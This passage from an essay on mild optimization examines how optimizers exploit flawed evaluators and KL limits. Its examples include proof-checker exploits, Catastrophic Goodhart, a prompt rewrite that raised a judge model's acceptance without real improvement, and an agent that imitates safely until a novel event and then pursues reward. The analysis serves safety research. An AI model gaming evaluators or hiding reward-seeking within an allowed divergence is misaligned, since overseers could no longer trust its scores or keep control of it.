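Search exploited gaps in the programs that checked AlphaEvolve's functions and in those that checked Kripner and Straka's proofs. The researchers had time to notice because a bad function or proof has no effect while people examine it.

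Supporters of strong optimization can fairly reply that much valuable work can be checked before anyone relies on it, including mathematics, verified software and many engineering designs. But a plan to manage an economy or prevent an AI catastrophe has no equivalent of Lean, and carrying it out may be the only complete test. Yudkowsky's argument is about those tasks, so success in mathematics does little to answer it.

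### When the evaluator is wrong

With a flawed evaluator, a mild optimizer can do better than a strong one, even if harm to the outside world is no concern. Suppose the true quality of a policy's outputs is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The evaluator measures quality exactly, except that it adds ten points to one output in 1,000, chosen at random. The table shows the average true quality of a quantilizer's output.

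| q | Perfect evaluator | Flawed evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1.74 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 2.43 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 3.96 | 1.75 |

At q = 0.01, nine tenths of the slice is still very good outputs. At q = 0.001, every output in the slice has the faulty bonus, and the benefit of selection disappears. Quality recovers at q = 0.0001 because the quantilizer then picks the best of the faulty outputs. A designer who knew about the flaw could use this table to choose q = 0.01, but would probably fix the flaw instead.

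Optimizing against learned evaluators produces a similar rise and fall. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes a study that Leo Gao and colleagues first released in 2022. Gao's team built a "real" reward and a simpler proxy that closely agreed with it on the base policy's outputs. They optimized the proxy and measured the amount of optimization by KL divergence from the base policy. The real reward followed roughly a downward-opening parabola, so moderate optimization raised it and further optimization undid the gains.

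A low KL divergence is no protection if the evaluator occasionally makes enormous errors. Suppose its error exceeds t with probability 1/t² under the base policy. An agent could choose an output whose error exceeds t with probability 1/√t, and follow the base policy the rest of the time. Its average score rises by about √t or more, while its KL divergence is at most (2 log t)/√t. For t = 100 million, the score rises by about 10,000 and the divergence is under 0.004 nats. True quality hardly changes, because the agent still follows the base policy 99.99% of the time.

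In 2024 Thomas Kwa and colleagues named this kind of failure "Catastrophic Goodhart". It requires heavy-tailed errors, meaning that the chance of an error above t falls more slowly than exponentially as t grows. If that chance were e^−t, each unit of false score would require about one nat, and a penalty could control it. Designers can also cap the score, for example by using a proof checker that only accepts or rejects and so cannot award 100 million points.

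Defenders of best-of-n can reply that, in practice, nobody can draw enough samples to find the output in this example, which has a base probability of 1 in 10¹⁶. Reinforcement learning is less limited because it can make such an output more probable in stages if intermediate outputs also score well.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares three ways of optimizing a language model: changing its weights, selecting among its outputs and rewriting its prompt. Wahi argues that distance from the base policy is not enough to rank them by danger, because a large change may lead to outputs that the evaluator scores accurately, while a small one may concentrate on nearby outputs that it misjudges. Selection does no harm if the evaluator's only error is to add the same constant to every score, even though every score is then wrong.

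One example in the paper is a defect-detection system in commercial use. An automatic revision of its prompt raised a judge model's acceptance rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used vocabulary the judge favoured, but the system identified defects no more precisely than before. Wahi also cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues, in which true quality under selection can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall at once, or fall and later recover.

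This complicates both views. Yudkowsky's side can point out that even a modest departure may be enough to exploit a bad evaluator. The other side can answer that what matters is how common the evaluator's errors are among the outputs that selection favours, and that people can measure and reduce this, as they largely did in the mathematical cases.

### Imitating a trusted policy

So far, the base distribution has been either the trusted behaviour itself or a different policy. In practice, an AI system has only a learned imitation of human behaviour. Cohen and colleagues found that staying close to this imitation may give no protection, even when the people it imitates are perfectly safe.

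A two-action example shows the basic problem. A trusted person never takes a certain action, but an imitation of that person takes it one time in 1,000 because its training data couldn't rule the action out. The imitation is close to the person by the usual training measure, KL(person‖imitation), which is about 0.001. An agent that copies the imitation exactly has zero divergence from it, but KL(agent‖person) is infinite because the agent sometimes does what the person never does.

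Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator. It considers every computable hypothesis about how the person acts, gives shorter programs more weight, and updates these weights as it observes more behaviour. The argument has four steps:

1. Take any hypothesis about the person, and any simple event that has never happened. A second hypothesis predicts the same behaviour until that event, and afterwards predicts that the person will act so as to get nearly the highest possible reward.
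2. The second program is longer by some number of bits, Δ. The extra length describes the reward, the event and how close to the maximum the behaviour comes, plus a small constant.
3. The imitator therefore gives the second hypothesis at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first. No amount of data can change this ratio before the event, because both hypotheses have made the same predictions.
4. When the event happens, an agent can start to pursue reward at a total cost of about Δ bits of KL divergence from the imitator, for the whole period that follows.

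The number of bits required does not grow with the length of that period. Suppose Δ is 1,000 bits. If an agent makes 100,000 decisions and may depart from the imitator by 0.01 bits at each, it may depart by 1,000 bits in total. It could imitate people faithfully until something new happened and then use all 1,000 bits to pursue reward. This is the same compounding problem, even though each step looks extremely mild.

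More training data helps very little. As the imitator's training data grows, the simplest event missing from it becomes more complex, but Cohen and colleagues proved that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare the problem to that of self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The theorem does not rule out a safe mild optimizer if a strict limit covers its whole lifetime. A quantilizer that chooses one lifelong policy with q = 0.01 can raise the probability of the reward-seeking policy by a factor of at most 100, which is harmless if the imitator gave that policy a probability of only 2^−1,000. But this agent has just 6.6 bits of selection for everything it will ever do, half of what move 37 took. The theorem also gives only a minimum for the imitator's weight on reward-seeking,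 and the actual weight could be much higher.

It is unclear how closely real language models resemble the ideal imitator. Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, using reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. They found that the base model tended not to rule out simple behaviours and that the trained agent exploited this, with results they call bad but not catastrophic. They acknowledge that current systems were too weak to show the predicted failure exactly, and that the experiment leaves some steps of the argument unconfirmed, including the claim that the policies with the highest reward are simple.

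They propose changing the imitator rather than the way designers measure distance. Total variation distance, for instance, is a worse measure because a limit of 0.01 lets an agent do anything 1% of the time, even if its base is a perfect copy of the trusted person. The new imitator would ask a person for help when it is uncertain, instead of giving some probability to everything it cannot exclude. Its ideal version is impossible to compute, and nobody had tested an approximation when the paper came out.

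A mild optimizer might well have stopped before move 37 and asked a professional, who could easily have rejected the move, as the commentators' first reactions suggest. Asking works better for a proof, because a person can check one they couldn't have found.
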